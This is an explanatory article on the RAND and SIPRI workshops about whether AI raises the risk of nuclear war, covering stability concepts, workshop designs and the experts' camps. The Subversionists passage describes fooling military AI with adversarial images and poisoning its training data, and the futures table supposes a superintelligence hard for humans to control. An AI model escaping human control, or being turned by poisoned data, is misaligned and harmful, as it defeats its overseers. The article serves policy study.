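# The RAND and SIPRI expert workshops on artificial intelligence and the risk of nuclear war

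## What did the workshops ask, and what is nuclear strategic stability?

The RAND and SIPRI workshops were two series of meetings in which specialists in nuclear strategy and specialists in artificial intelligence (AI) discussed whether AI makes nuclear war more or less likely. The RAND Corporation, a non-profit American research organisation, ran its series in 2017. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which studies armed conflict and arms control, began its own in 2018 and held workshops in several regions.

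RAND asked whether AI might stabilise or destabilise the nuclear balance by 2040. Geist and Lohn (2018) reported in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* that participants saw significant potential for AI to upset the foundations of nuclear stability by then. Neither the nuclear specialists nor the AI specialists agreed among themselves on how or why it would do so.

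SIPRI's researchers asked what nuclear-armed states could gain from recent advances in AI, how much those states were investing in them, how they would affect stability in each region, and how to reduce the danger. Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, thought it was too early to determine the net effect. They expected both stabilising and destabilising effects, depending on the country and its rivals.

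These answers are compatible, despite how they sound. RAND's participants were judging what AI might do more than twenty years ahead, while SIPRI declined to give an overall judgement. Geist and Lohn also wrote that nobody could yet predict which of their scenarios would happen.

### Deterrence and the forces that have to survive

Deterrence means discouraging an attack on oneself or an ally by threatening to retaliate. Against a nuclear-armed enemy, the threat is credible only if the victim could still strike back after a nuclear attack. Strategists call this a second-strike capability. The United States and the Soviet Union both had it for much of the Cold War, and the result was mutual assured destruction, in which an all-out attack by either would have left both societies in ruins. Geist and Lohn describe this as a condition that the two superpowers found themselves in and hoped to escape,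 rather than a strategy that either had chosen.

Mutual destruction made a Soviet nuclear attack on the United States irrational, but it also made an American promise to fight a nuclear war for West Germany hard to believe. Denis Healey, a former British defence minister, reckoned that a 5 per cent chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, while the Europeans needed 95 per cent to feel reassured. American planners therefore developed a range of responses scaled to the provocation, a doctrine that Geist and Lohn call assured retaliation. On their account, a new technology such as AI can do harm without making nuclear war winnable, simply by casting doubt on retaliation at some level of conflict. That doubt is already greatest about guarantees to allies.

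Counterforce means using nuclear or conventional weapons to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy can use them, which threatens its ability to launch a second strike. Missiles in fixed silos have become vulnerable because attackers know where they are and modern warheads are accurate enough to hit them. The United States, Russia and China have therefore all put part of their forces on submarines or mobile launchers. Submarines hide in the ocean. A mobile missile moves regularly by road or rail, so an attacker must either track it constantly or blanket its whole patrol area with nuclear warheads, which is practical only if other intelligence has already narrowed the area down.

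Planners call such forces survivable because the enemy does not know where they are. A truck or a submarine is not hard to destroy once found, so its survival depends on the limits of the enemy's sensors and of the people and programs that interpret the data. Better automated analysis would reduce those limits. The state that owns the missiles may also react long before the analysis works, because it cannot be sure what its rival's system can do. Geist and Lohn suggest that a capability that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that already works.

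### Strategic stability and its kinds

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first or to build up its nuclear forces. Geist and Lohn divide it into three kinds by time scale. First-strike stability holds when no state could launch a surprise attack without serious fear of devastating retaliation. Crisis stability concerns a confrontation already under way, as in Berlin and Cuba in the early 1960s, when leaders fear looking weak and move nuclear forces to send signals. Arms race stability concerns the long competition between crises, in which each side decides whether to enlarge or upgrade its arsenal in response to the other.

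A measure that helps with one of these can damage another. Suppose a state arranges its forces so that any nuclear attack on it automatically triggers a massive response. This deters surprise attacks very well, because an enemy can no longer hope to escape retaliation because the state's leaders are dead or lose their nerve. But in a crisis, when forces are on alert and some are moving, a stray missile or a faulty sensor could set off the whole response before any leader has had a chance to think. Geist and Lohn call large automatic retaliation "a recipe for disaster" in these circumstances. The strategist Herman Kahn had made much the same point around 1960 with a thought experiment in how not to conduct nuclear strategy. He imagined "doomsday machines", computers programmed to recognise an unacceptable provocation and retaliate. The Soviet Union later built a command system, Perimetr, that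 came close to this.

The two institutes did not define stability in the same way.

| | Geist and Lohn (RAND) | Boulanin and colleagues (SIPRI) |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic stability | Adversaries lack a significant incentive for provocative behaviour | No incentive to use nuclear weapons first, and none to build up a nuclear force |
| First-strike stability | No state can attack out of the blue without significant fear of devastating retaliation | Not a separate category |
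| Crisis stability | States prevent or manage escalation during a crisis | No incentive to use nuclear weapons first |
| Arms race stability | No exploitable inequalities in military capabilities | No incentive to build up a nuclear force |

RAND's definition is wider because "provocative behaviour" can cover a conventional invasion or a threatening deployment as well as a nuclear strike. This breadth is appropriate, since nuclear crises usually start with something smaller. But Geist and Lohn never say what counts as provocative, so two people could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether a situation is stable. Their definition of arms race stability is also demanding. Read literally, it would make a stable relationship between a large nuclear power and a small one almost impossible, however safe each felt.

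SIPRI's 2020 report uses the term in what it calls the narrowest sense, which excludes conventional aggression below the nuclear threshold and the reassurance of allies. It adds that countries should be confident that adversaries cannot undermine their nuclear deterrent by any means. That condition had been the entire definition a year earlier, when Boulanin (2019) introduced the first of SIPRI's three volumes of essays, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, and explicitly included cyber means among the threats. Under this definition, a weapon that does not work can still reduce stability if it makes a country less confident in its deterrent. RAND's participants reached the same conclusion through different reasoning.

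Neither definition covers error. A state with no incentive to attack can still launch its missiles because a computer has failed. SIPRI treats this separately as part of nuclear risk, the likelihood that someone uses a nuclear weapon. Separating stability from risk is useful because AI could in principle make a nuclear balance less stable while making a particular kind of accident rarer.

Both definitions also come from a contest between two sides. Geist and Lohn count nine nuclear-armed states today, with overlapping rivalries, and concede that theorists still have much work to do on stability among so many. Their example is American interest in tracking the mobile launchers of a minor nuclear power. Russia and China both fear that the same technology could mature into a threat to their own, more sophisticated forces, even though they are not the target.

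### Early warning and the pressure to launch

A state that doubts whether its missiles would survive an attack can also fire them before the attack arrives. This requires early warning, meaning the satellites, radars and analysis a state uses to detect a missile attack. Satellites pick up the hot exhaust plume of a rising missile, radars follow the incoming warheads later in their flight, and computers combine the data for the officers on duty. Geist and Lohn use the term "launch under attack" for launching on this information instead of riding out the attack and retaliating afterwards. SIPRI uses "launch on warning" for a second strike that leaders may order once they have detected the enemy's first strike.

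The posture protects vulnerable missiles but leaves leaders only minutes to decide how to respond, based on machine warnings of an attack that has not yet landed. The Soviet Union planned on this basis until the end of the Cold War because its commanders doubted that their arsenal would survive an American counterforce strike. Petr Topychkanov, a SIPRI researcher, writes in Boulanin's edited volume that the principle lost its central place in Russian planning after the Soviet collapse, as the warning network decayed. Geist and Lohn see Russia drifting back towards it, since the country is again investing in large silo-based missiles that would probably not survive a first strike.

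Both American and Soviet early-warning systems have given false alarms. In November 1979, a software simulation of a Soviet attack appeared on the live displays of American command posts, and in June 1980 a failed computer chip produced reports of incoming missiles whose number kept changing. According to Boulanin and colleagues, both alarms reached missile crews while senior officers were still conferring. The raw data from satellites and radars then showed no attack.

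The best-known case occurred in the Soviet Union shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre of Oko, a new satellite warning system, when his display showed five missiles on their way from the United States. Relations were very bad, as Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks before, according to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*. Petrov and his team could not tell whether the alarm was genuine. He thought it odd that anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he did not entirely trust the new system, and ground-based radars were not confirming the launches, as the broadcaster RFE/RL recounts. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The cause turned out to be sunlight reflecting off the tops of clouds, which a computer program had failed to filter out. His superiors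 later reprimanded him for gaps in his logbook but did not otherwise punish him, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77*. It is not certain that he prevented a war. RFE/RL assumes that commanders would have approved a counterstrike had he passed the warning on, but Topychkanov points out that the launch decision was never Petrov's and that other Soviet sources of warning did not support the Oko alert.

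### Accidental, inadvertent and deliberate escalation

If Soviet leaders had launched that night, analysts would have called it accidental escalation, which happens when an unplanned event, such as a technical failure or an unauthorised act, causes a conflict to cross a threshold. The relevant threshold here is the point at which a state may use its nuclear weapons.

In inadvertent escalation, a state intensifies a conflict on purpose but does not know that its adversary will treat the act as crossing a threshold. For example, it might launch a conventional air raid on a radar station that it considers part of the air defences, but that the defender relies on to detect nuclear attack. No equipment has to malfunction for this to happen. In deliberate escalation, a state crosses the threshold knowingly, perhaps because it expects to lose its nuclear weapons within the hour and would rather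 use them.

SIPRI's participants sorted their scenarios into these three types. Geist and Lohn use the terms more loosely, calling escalation "inadvertent" in almost any crisis that gets out of control while states are manoeuvring their forces. The stricter usage is more helpful because each type needs a different remedy. More reliable software might prevent an accident, but it would not help a state that has misjudged what its enemy values.

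### What "artificial intelligence" meant in 2017–2020

Geist and Lohn used the term "artificial intelligence" informally. They included recent and future advances in making machines do what had required human effort, but left out tasks that computers had been doing for a long time. Deep neural networks, which are programs made of many layers of simple connected units that adjust themselves to examples, impressed people in 2017. DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which combined such networks with an older technique of searching through possible moves, beat the world's best Go player in May 2017, the month RAND's workshops began. Geist and Lohn also mention everyday uses such as planning a driving route, scheduling, and answering simple e-mails. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, Lohn and Geist (2018) called the AI of the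 day impressive "but specialized".

SIPRI concentrated on machine learning and autonomy. In machine learning, a program finds statistical regularities in examples instead of following rules written by engineers. Boulanin gives the example of telling cats from dogs in pictures. Nobody can state the difference in mathematical terms, but a program can work out how to tell them apart if it is given enough pictures, perhaps millions. Because programs learn this way, they do badly on material unlike their training data, and their designers often cannot explain why they gave a particular answer. Boulanin also described generative adversarial networks, pairs of networks that compete to produce and detect fake images, as a possible next major advance in the field.

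Autonomy meant a machine's ability to carry out a task without human input while responding to its surroundings. The civilian example was self-driving cars, and the nuclear example was Status-6, later named Poseidon, a Russian underwater drone with a nuclear reactor and a nuclear warhead. It needs some ability to steer itself because radio contact under water is difficult. The strategists at the workshops therefore saw AI mainly as a way to recognise things in large amounts of data and to guide vehicles out of reach of their operators.

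Machines with general, human-like intelligence played little part in the workshops. SIPRI set them aside as science fiction for the foreseeable future. Large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can answer questions on almost any subject, came into general use only in late 2022, after the workshops. RAND's participants did discuss decision support systems, software that advises human decision makers but does not act. But the adviser Geist and Lohn had in mind was a descendant of AlphaGo that would progress from Go to the war-themed computer game StarCraft and, they thought, perhaps to parts of a military wargame by 2040.

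## How did RAND and SIPRI run their workshops?

RAND held three one-day meetings in the United States in under six weeks, and two of its researchers then wrote one report on them. SIPRI held four two-day meetings in Europe, Asia and North America over the course of a year. It published 34 essays by participants, and then a long report by its own staff.

### RAND's three meetings in 2017

RAND's workshops were part of Security 2040, an in-house initiative that used political, technological, social and demographic trends to picture the main security problems of 2040. So the date applied to the whole initiative and was not an estimate of when some AI capability would arrive. According to Geist and Lohn, RAND paid for the work with gifts from its supporters and its own operating income.

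The organisers began with geopolitics, because they thought it easier to foresee relations between states than the development of AI. At RAND's office in Santa Monica, California, on 1 May 2017, they gave 16 participants four sketches of a world in which conflicts between nuclear powers had become more acute. Many of the 16 were RAND's own researchers on nuclear weapons or AI. The sketches were:

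- a resurgent Russia, in which New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear arms, collapses and Russia gains a significant advantage in such arms by the early 2030s
- a rising China, which gradually enlarges its strategic nuclear arsenal until it matches those of the United States and Russia
- a successful limited use, in which Pakistan fires tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, and so persuades India to withdraw an invading force
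- a regional nuclear war, in which a collapsing North Korean regime lashes out at South Korea, Japan and China and devastates the region.

AI does not appear in any of these. The participants first had to fill in the technical details of each state's forces, including the number and quality of its missiles, submarines and bombers and the networks it used for reconnaissance, communication and command. They did this to find where a nuclear-armed state might want AI. A group working on the rise of China, for instance, would have to decide roughly how many mobile launchers China had, and how often American satellites passed over them, before it could say whether better image analysis would make a difference.

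The participants also assumed that future weapons would resemble those already under development in 2017, since armed forces buy equipment slowly and AI can advance much faster. This is a safe assumption for the largest items. Maaike Verbruggen, a researcher in Brussels who wrote for Topychkanov's edited volume *South Asian Perspectives* (2020), lists new classes of missile submarine that Britain, France and the United States expected to bring into service between the late 2020s and the early 2030s. Those boats should still be at sea in 2040. The premise about geopolitics is less safe, since the organisers' own four sketches have little in common. But the organisers claimed only that geopolitics was more predictable than AI, which is a weak claim, and the sketches gave the participants something definite to work on.

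The Santa Monica group seemed to agree that advanced AI would probably be destabilising in a future standoff. It also suggested that every destabilising technology would have a stabilising one to counter it, and RAND took this idea into the next meeting.

That meeting took place in San Francisco on 25 May, with 19 participants. Seven described their field as AI, five as national security, three as both and four as neither. The AI participants included prominent figures from companies, universities and non-profit research organisations. The security participants included nuclear-weapon experts from the national laboratories, the government centres that design and maintain American warheads.

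The participants split into subgroups to discuss whether AI could allow a state to track and target an enemy's retaliatory forces, whether leaders should take advice from AI on nuclear matters in a crisis or a war, and what people trying to control AI could learn from the history of nuclear arms control. The make-up of the subgroups seems to have mattered a great deal. On tracking, a subgroup dominated by nuclear-security experts and another that included a prominent specialist in generative adversarial networks (paired programs that learn to make convincing fakes) reached opposite conclusions.

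RAND's last meeting, at its office in Arlington, Virginia, on 9 June, was mainly for people who work on policy. Of the 15 participants, eight focused on nuclear issues and five on AI, though most of the five worked on AI policy rather than AI research. The other two were experts on how the armed forces buy equipment. RAND researchers met with officials from the US Army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the State Department's arms control bureau. The organisers presented the problems that had come up in California and asked the participants what they would do about them.

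The Arlington group considered how to thwart an enemy that was using AI to make strategic forces vulnerable. It also discussed whether the United States should change its plans for modernising its nuclear forces, and found many weaknesses in the existing programme but no obviously better alternative. Finally, it discussed how AI might help with arms control and how states might use arms control to restrict AI.

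The Arlington participants discussed one of the most technical arguments from San Francisco, the AI researchers' point about machine-made fakes, but reached no consensus. Geist and Lohn suspect that most of the participants did not know the technical details well enough. This is a drawback of passing findings from one group to the next. The policy specialists had a clear list of problems to work on, but few people in the room could say how serious the technical ones were.

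Attendance at the three meetings totaled 50, though some people may have come to more than one. The meetings were held under the Chatham House Rule, which allows people to use what they hear but not to reveal who said it, so Geist and Lohn don't name the participants. Geist has a doctorate in Russian history and Lohn is an engineer, so their backgrounds matched the two halves of the subject. RAND published their synthesis in April 2018 in its Perspective series, which offers expert views on current policy issues.

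The synthesis combines the discussions with a good deal of history and deterrence theory, so it is not always clear which points came from the participants and which from the authors. Geist and Lohn tend to describe the balance of opinion with phrases such as "participants seemed to agree". They warn that the AI engineers who came were probably more interested in AI safety than is usual in their field, so the view that AI will change little may have been under-represented.

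### SIPRI's four meetings in 2018 and 2019

SIPRI called its project "Mapping the impact of machine learning and autonomy on strategic stability". The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a philanthropic foundation, funded it for two years. Boulanin and colleagues thought that there were few existing studies, and that many focused on the West and many treated the topic in the abstract. There was also a diplomatic gap, because governments were discussing autonomous weapons under a United Nations convention that covers only conventional weapons.

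The project began with two questions, which Lora Saalman, one of its leaders, sets out in her edited volume *East Asian Perspectives* (2019). The first was whether, and to what extent, machine learning and autonomy would become the focus of an arms race among nuclear-armed states. The second was how this might affect calculations of strategic stability and nuclear risk within and between regions.

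SIPRI divided its subject by region, whereas RAND divided it into future worlds. Boulanin gives three purposes for the regional workshops. SIPRI wanted to make AI experts and nuclear experts more aware of what AI could do to nuclear weapons and doctrines, and to have people from different parts of the world exchange their national and regional views. It also wanted the participants to work out how AI would affect relations between states in each region. Its hypothesis was that the effects would differ between the Euro-Atlantic area, East Asia and South Asia.

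The series opened in Stockholm on 22–23 May 2018. SIPRI counted more than 35 academics, officials, and military and technical experts from 14 countries. Most of the countries were European, but they also included the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, New Zealand and Pakistan. Boulanin, Saalman, Topychkanov and their colleague Fei Su led the workshop. The meeting consisted of panel discussions and two break-out sessions, in which smaller groups analysed the risks that military AI could pose to strategic stability and how to reduce them.

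SIPRI held its East Asian meeting in Beijing on 6–7 September 2018 with the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a research organisation. According to SIPRI, more than 35 experts came from China, India, Japan, Pakistan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. The Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, also lists France and Britain. The break-out groups in Beijing built their own scenarios, whereas the Santa Monica participants had filled in scenarios that RAND gave them. The Beijing approach made it easier for participants to raise dangers that the organisers had not thought of, but harder to compare the groups' conclusions.

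SIPRI held the South Asian meeting in Colombo on 25–26 February 2019 with the Pathfinder Foundation, a Sri Lankan organisation. SIPRI reported that more than 30 experts attended. They came from India, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, China, Russia, South Korea, Taiwan, the European Union and the United States. The local participants came from the Lakshman Kadirgamar Institute, Colombo University and SimCentric Technologies, according to Daily FT's *PF, SIPRI join in addressing Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019).

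Topychkanov explains that Indian authors object to the term "South Asia" in discussions of nuclear weapons because it leaves out China, which they regard as the greatest nuclear threat to India. The term fits Pakistan better, since Pakistan's nuclear doctrine is directed at India. Chinese experts took part in the Colombo workshop, which partly made up for the omission.

The final workshop, held in New York on 8–9 May 2019, covered all three regions together. SIPRI ran it with the EastWest Institute, a think tank where Saalman was also a vice-president, at the Carnegie Corporation's premises. The EastWest Institute's *SIPRI Co-hosts Workshop in New York on the Impact of Emerging Technologies* (2019) reports that more than 25 people from 11 countries attended. Presentations alternated with scenarios. One of the talks was *Nuclear command and control and AI* (2019) by Pavel Podvig, a specialist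 on Russian nuclear forces. Years earlier, he had written the definition of strategic stability that SIPRI adopted for its volumes, which is based on states' confidence in their own deterrent. According to SIPRI, the meeting closed with a long discussion of confidence-building measures, which are steps, such as exchanging information, that make rivals less likely to misread each other.

The attendance lists for all four meetings include experts from China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. This gave the series some continuity, and Indians and Pakistanis, for example, discussed their rivalry at meetings outside Colombo as well. Israel is listed only for Stockholm. North Korea is not listed for any meeting, so what the participants said about its forces came from outsiders.

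SIPRI also mentions events in Geneva and Seoul in its acknowledgements. The Seoul event, which SIPRI held with the Swedish embassy in February 2020, was a launch for the East Asian volume, not a fifth workshop.

### From discussion to print

After each regional workshop, SIPRI published signed essays by some of the participants. Boulanin describes the Stockholm essays as, by and large, more developed versions of the presentations, revised to reflect the discussion that followed. His volume on the Euro-Atlantic region came out in May 2019 with 14 contributors. Saalman's, on East Asia, followed in October 2019 with 13, and Topychkanov's, on South Asia, in April 2020 with eight. Only Topychkanov wrote for two of the volumes, so there were 34 authors in all, four of them from the team that had led the Stockholm workshop. The New York meeting's findings went into the final report rather than a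 separate volume.

Most contributors to Boulanin's volume worked at universities, research institutes and think tanks, but two were officials of the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs. The contributors to Topychkanov's volume included a retired Indian rear admiral, a researcher at a strategic studies centre in Islamabad, and a law lecturer who coordinated the Sri Lankan branch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which seeks a ban on autonomous weapons. Readers can take these positions into account, which they cannot do with RAND's anonymous summary. The contributors spoke only for themselves, and the editors state that the essays do not represent the views of SIPRI or the Carnegie Corporation.

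Signing can discourage experts from discussing sensitive subjects, however. Researchers in India and Pakistan generally avoid exploring how their own countries might use nuclear weapons or suffer a nuclear accident, Topychkanov writes, because others may see this as exposing weaknesses. Saalman noticed similar caution among the Japanese participants in SIPRI's workshops, who concentrated on arms control in general and on relations among China, Russia and the United States. This left Japan's own military use of AI unclear, but she thought their focus understandable given their military and official positions.

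Most of the people at the workshops did not write an essay. Some of their remarks appear without names in the editors' introductions and conclusions. For instance, Saalman credits a point about nuclear risk in the region to "one East Asian participant".

SIPRI published the final report in June 2020, having originally promised it for the autumn of 2019. Boulanin, Saalman, Topychkanov, Su and their research assistant Moa Peldán Carlsson wrote it, drawing on the workshops and on a large collection of material about AI and military modernisation in each nuclear-armed state. An outside reviewer, Erin Dumbacher, and several SIPRI colleagues commented on the text. Boulanin and colleagues accept sole responsibility for its contents, so the workshop participants did not necessarily agree on its conclusions.

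By this stage the two original questions had become four: what AI could offer nuclear-armed states, how much they were investing in it, how it would affect stability in each region, and how to reduce the danger. Each has its own chapter. The chapter on investment also covers why states wanted AI and whether they had concrete plans to use it in their nuclear forces.

Boulanin and colleagues also developed the regional hypothesis. They expected the effect of military AI in a region to depend on the size and sophistication of its nuclear and conventional arsenals, and on how quickly its states adopt new technology. They also listed geography, political tensions, whether rivals are technologically equal, and how mature their strategic relationship is. For example, two neighbours with similar technology and a long history of arms control talks should react to each other's AI differently from two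 that have neither. But SIPRI did not weight or rank the factors, so the hypothesis does not give a firm prediction for any one region.

To find out about investment and plans, the authors examined each of the eight states that openly possess nuclear weapons. They left out Israel, which neither confirms nor denies having them. They had to rely on open sources, which contained little detail about nuclear forces. In SIPRI's *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk*, the press release for the report, Boulanin said that any answer about who would bring AI into nuclear forces, when and how could only be speculative, because the states had not been transparent. The national surveys are therefore better evidence of what governments said they wanted from AI than of what they had installed.

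The two designs compare as follows.

| | RAND | SIPRI |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | Three one-day workshops in Santa Monica, San Francisco and Arlington, May–June 2017 | Four two-day workshops in Stockholm, Beijing, Colombo and New York, May 2018–May 2019 |
| Attendance | 16, 19 and 15 | Over 35, over 35, over 30 and over 25 |
| Participants | Nuclear and AI specialists, with people from American government and industry | Academic, diplomatic, legal, military and technical experts from many countries |
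| Starting point | Four geopolitical scenarios supplied by the organisers | Relations between states in each region |
| Time horizon | 2040 | Foreseeable advances, with no fixed year |
| Funding | Gifts from supporters and operating income | Carnegie Corporation of New York |
| Attribution | Chatham House Rule, with no participants named | Signed essays, with other participants' remarks unattributed |
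| Publications | One synthesis by two authors, April 2018 | Three volumes of essays, May 2019–April 2020, and a staff report, June 2020 |

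## What did the RAND participants agree on, and what divided them?

RAND's participants broadly agreed that advanced AI could severely compromise strategic stability, but they did not agree on how or why. According to Geist and Lohn, the participants thought the danger was especially serious in a world with many nuclear rivals.

The agreement is limited because it covers only what AI could do. Someone who doubts that AI will ever find hidden missiles can still accept that it would be dangerous if AI found them all. Geist and Lohn give no probabilities and report no vote.

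Some participants also hoped that AI would eventually make nuclear war less likely. According to the World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war* (2018), they thought AI might check whether countries were keeping to non-proliferation agreements, or keep leaders from making bad decisions under pressure. They placed this far in the future, so their hope is compatible with the fear of what might happen before then.

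### The break-in period

The participants also agreed that the riskiest time comes immediately after AI makes a new capability possible, such as tracking missile launchers or advising leaders on escalation. Geist and Lohn call this the break-in period. Errors and misunderstandings are relatively likely then because nobody yet knows the system's limitations well. The risk should fall as the technology improves, and eventually the system may make fewer mistakes than people doing the same job. A state that develops the capability in peacetime can wait for those improvements before fielding it, but a state that feels threatened may not. The World Economic Forum notes that the Soviet Union, fearing it would fall behind the United States, rushed the Oko warning system into service only months before Petrov's false alarm.

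A later article, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes a similar cycle. In early "hype periods", people overestimate a technology, which encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it. Later there may be "trust gaps", when people underestimate the technology. On this account the danger depends on how far people's beliefs about a system differ from its actual performance, so a mediocre system whose operators know its faults could be safer than a better one that they trust too much.

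The idea of a break-in period applies better to early warning than to tracking. A more reliable warning system benefits both sides by producing fewer false alarms, while a more reliable tracking system makes the other side's missiles easier to destroy. The target state may then be less uncertain about its position, but it has even more reason to build extra missiles or plan to launch early. New software can also bring new faults, so there may be many break-in periods instead of one.

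### Four futures for AI

How long the danger lasts depends partly on how AI develops. Geist and Lohn describe four schools of thought. They did not think that anyone could rigorously justify one over the others, although supporters often argued emphatically for their own. Most participants knew all four and could make the case for each:

- AI reaches a plateau, in which progress stops once current techniques mature, perhaps because computer hardware stops improving. Only a few participants suggested this. It differs from the "AI winters" of the past, when funding and public interest fell but research continued to advance.
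- AI makes continuous incremental progress through faster computers, better algorithms, more data and lower costs. The gains look mundane at any one moment, but over two decades they could be astonishing. Geist and Lohn considered this arguably the most plausible reading of recent trends.
- AI makes a limited breakout, a sudden large jump that still leaves it inferior to humans in some respects. For example, a program might keep rewriting itself to become more intelligent until it reached the limits of its hardware.
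- AI becomes a superintelligence that hopelessly outmatches humans. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that a self-improving AI might do this within hours or minutes, and would then either solve humanity's problems or destroy it. Most AI experts did not seem to regard this as imminent or inevitable.

Geist and Lohn focus on incremental progress and limited breakout, which they treat as almost the same case. Either would lead to machines that are far better than people at many complex tasks but still make mistakes. They set aside the two extremes, stalled progress and superintelligence, as having little relevance to nuclear strategy. If AI stalled, the nuclear balance would change little. A benevolent superintelligence would save humanity from nuclear war, and a malevolent one would have many other ways to kill everyone.

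A stall in AI progress would leave the nuclear balance much as it was only if it came early and rivals recognised it. Geist and Lohn say that a plateau might come only after considerable progress, and that gradual improvements to existing techniques might be enough for goals that armed forces have pursued for decades, such as automatic target recognition. They also cite missile defence as a technology that can fuel an arms race without being viable.

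Setting superintelligence aside makes sense for a world in which it already exists, but not for the years before. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* recounts a later argument by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that the prospect of a rival developing superintelligence could create opportunities for a disarming preventive strike. A government could act on that prospect even if superintelligence turned out to be impossible. RAND's participants made the same point about tracking systems, which can cause alarm even if they don't work.

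The exclusion also does not address the argument that superintelligence, even if unlikely, deserved attention because so much was at stake. Those who held this view were not claiming that superintelligence would matter for nuclear strategy in particular. A project on the nuclear balance could reasonably leave most of that subject to others, but the race to build such a machine is also a nuclear issue.

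A limited breakout is sudden, so it gives rivals less time to adapt and engineers less time to find faults than incremental progress would. If the break-in period is the most dangerous time, a breakout should be riskier than a gradual advance to the same point. Geist and Lohn nonetheless treat the two as one case, conceding only that the difference may matter for philosophy or preventive policy.

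SIPRI set tighter limits. Boulanin and colleagues discuss only narrow AI, meaning programs that carry out particular tasks, such as recognising objects or translating, and are unreliable outside them. They dismiss general, human-like AI as science fiction because, they say, even the most optimistic researchers agreed that it was. They cite an article about the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that the "singularity", when machine intelligence surpasses our own, will arrive by 2045. That is an odd source for their argument, as 2045 was only 25 years away.

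Focusing on narrow AI helped SIPRI examine nuclear forces one system at a time. But SIPRI excluded general AI on the grounds that it would not arrive, whereas RAND excluded superintelligence because nuclear strategy would no longer matter if superintelligence arrived. Faster progress than expected would undermine SIPRI's reason but not RAND's.

### Complacents, Alarmists and Subversionists

Geist and Lohn sort the participants' views on the nuclear consequences into three camps, without saying how many people belonged to each.

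Complacents think that AI will make things more efficient and transparent but will not profoundly change the nuclear balance. Their best argument is that the tasks that would upset the balance are too hard for AI. To judge whether a rival was about to escalate, an AI might have to interpret speeches, troop movements and private messages without knowing beforehand which of them mattered. Complacents would tend to call this problem "AI-complete", meaning that a computer could do it better than humans only if it were better than humans in general. They also doubt that AI could overcome gaps in the data or tell real weapons from decoys, even by 2040.

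One reason to be cautious about this argument is that people have misjudged which tasks require general intelligence. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, scholars once thought that a computer able to win at chess or Go would be "smart", but called it mere programming after a computer won. However, unlike a nuclear crisis, those games have fixed rules, so the Complacents could still be right.

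Alarmists think that AI will make existing forces vulnerable or otherwise upset the balance. They include people who would never entrust any part of a nuclear decision to an algorithm. Some participants had experience of earlier attempts to write such algorithms, and were uneasy because the programs had been inept and could not take account of emotions or ethics. The Alarmists' best argument applies even if AI does not work, because a state that wrongly thinks its rival can find its missiles will still feel pressure to strike first or build more. Geist told the World Economic Forum that fear of losing by hesitating could give people "itchier trigger fingers" while they were still nominally in control.

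Subversionists emphasise that an enemy can deceive AI. Boulanin and colleagues describe an experiment in which a program completely mislabelled a picture after changes too small for the human eye to notice. In another, researchers made images that meant nothing to people but that a program identified as familiar objects with over 99 per cent confidence. An enemy could also corrupt the data from which the AI learns, without hacking anything. For instance, it could repeatedly move its missiles out of their bases for harmless exercises until the program learned to treat such movements as routine. Geist and Lohn expect subversion to remain effective for a long time, though they note it may be harder in nuclear matters, where the attacker may not know exactly what information the AI uses.

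Their table sets the three camps against the possible futures, and can be put as follows.

| | AI winter | Limited breakout or continuous incremental progress | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complacents | Likely | Even advanced AI would have too little data for problems this complex | Unlikely ever to exist, but probably safer than humans if it did |
| Alarmists | Unlikely | AI that barely worked would still frighten rivals, and might fail when used | Certain to come eventually, and likely to destroy humanity, deliberately or not |
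| Subversionists | No particular view | An enemy could make AI fail disastrously, or a state could feel safer knowing that it can make a rival's AI fail | Hard to deceive, and equally hard for humans to control |

These positions are simplified, and a person could easily combine parts of different rows. Someone might think both that AI is easy to fool and that progress will soon stall. The table also has no row for the participants who hoped that AI would prevent war, although Geist and Lohn discuss that possibility elsewhere.

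The Subversionists can reach either conclusion because the effect of deceiving an AI depends on what the AI is used for. Suppose one country uses AI to search for another's mobile missiles. If the second country is confident it can fool the search, it has less reason to fear for its deterrent, and stability improves. Now suppose the first country relies on AI to warn it of an attack. If the second country believes it has found a pattern of launches that the AI will treat as safe, a surprise attack becomes more tempting.

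Even the reassuring case depends on what both countries believe. If the searching country does not realise that its AI has been fooled, it may attack because it thinks it can destroy all the missiles. The other country cannot easily correct this mistake without revealing how it hides its missiles. Geist and Lohn consider only the confidence of the country hiding its missiles. Deception is more likely to prevent an attack if the searching country at least knows that decoys are possible and doubts its own results.

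Geist later developed the reassuring side of the argument in his 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty*. According to Karadeniz's (2025) review of the same name, Geist thinks it is impossible to know everything an enemy is doing. The book proposes "fog-of-war machines", which deceive an enemy by combining AI-generated fakes with false signals and tricks against radar. If AI helps the hiding side more than the searching side, nuclear deterrence could hold.

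### Disagreements about machines and about governments

Complacents and Alarmists can both be right. If AI never becomes able to track mobile missiles, but China fears it will and enlarges its arsenal, the Complacents will have been right about the technology and the Alarmists about its effect on the arms race. In the World Economic Forum's account of the workshops, many AI experts doubted that the technology would be good enough by 2040 to play a significant role in nuclear decisions. The nuclear strategists replied that an adversary would only need to believe it was good enough.

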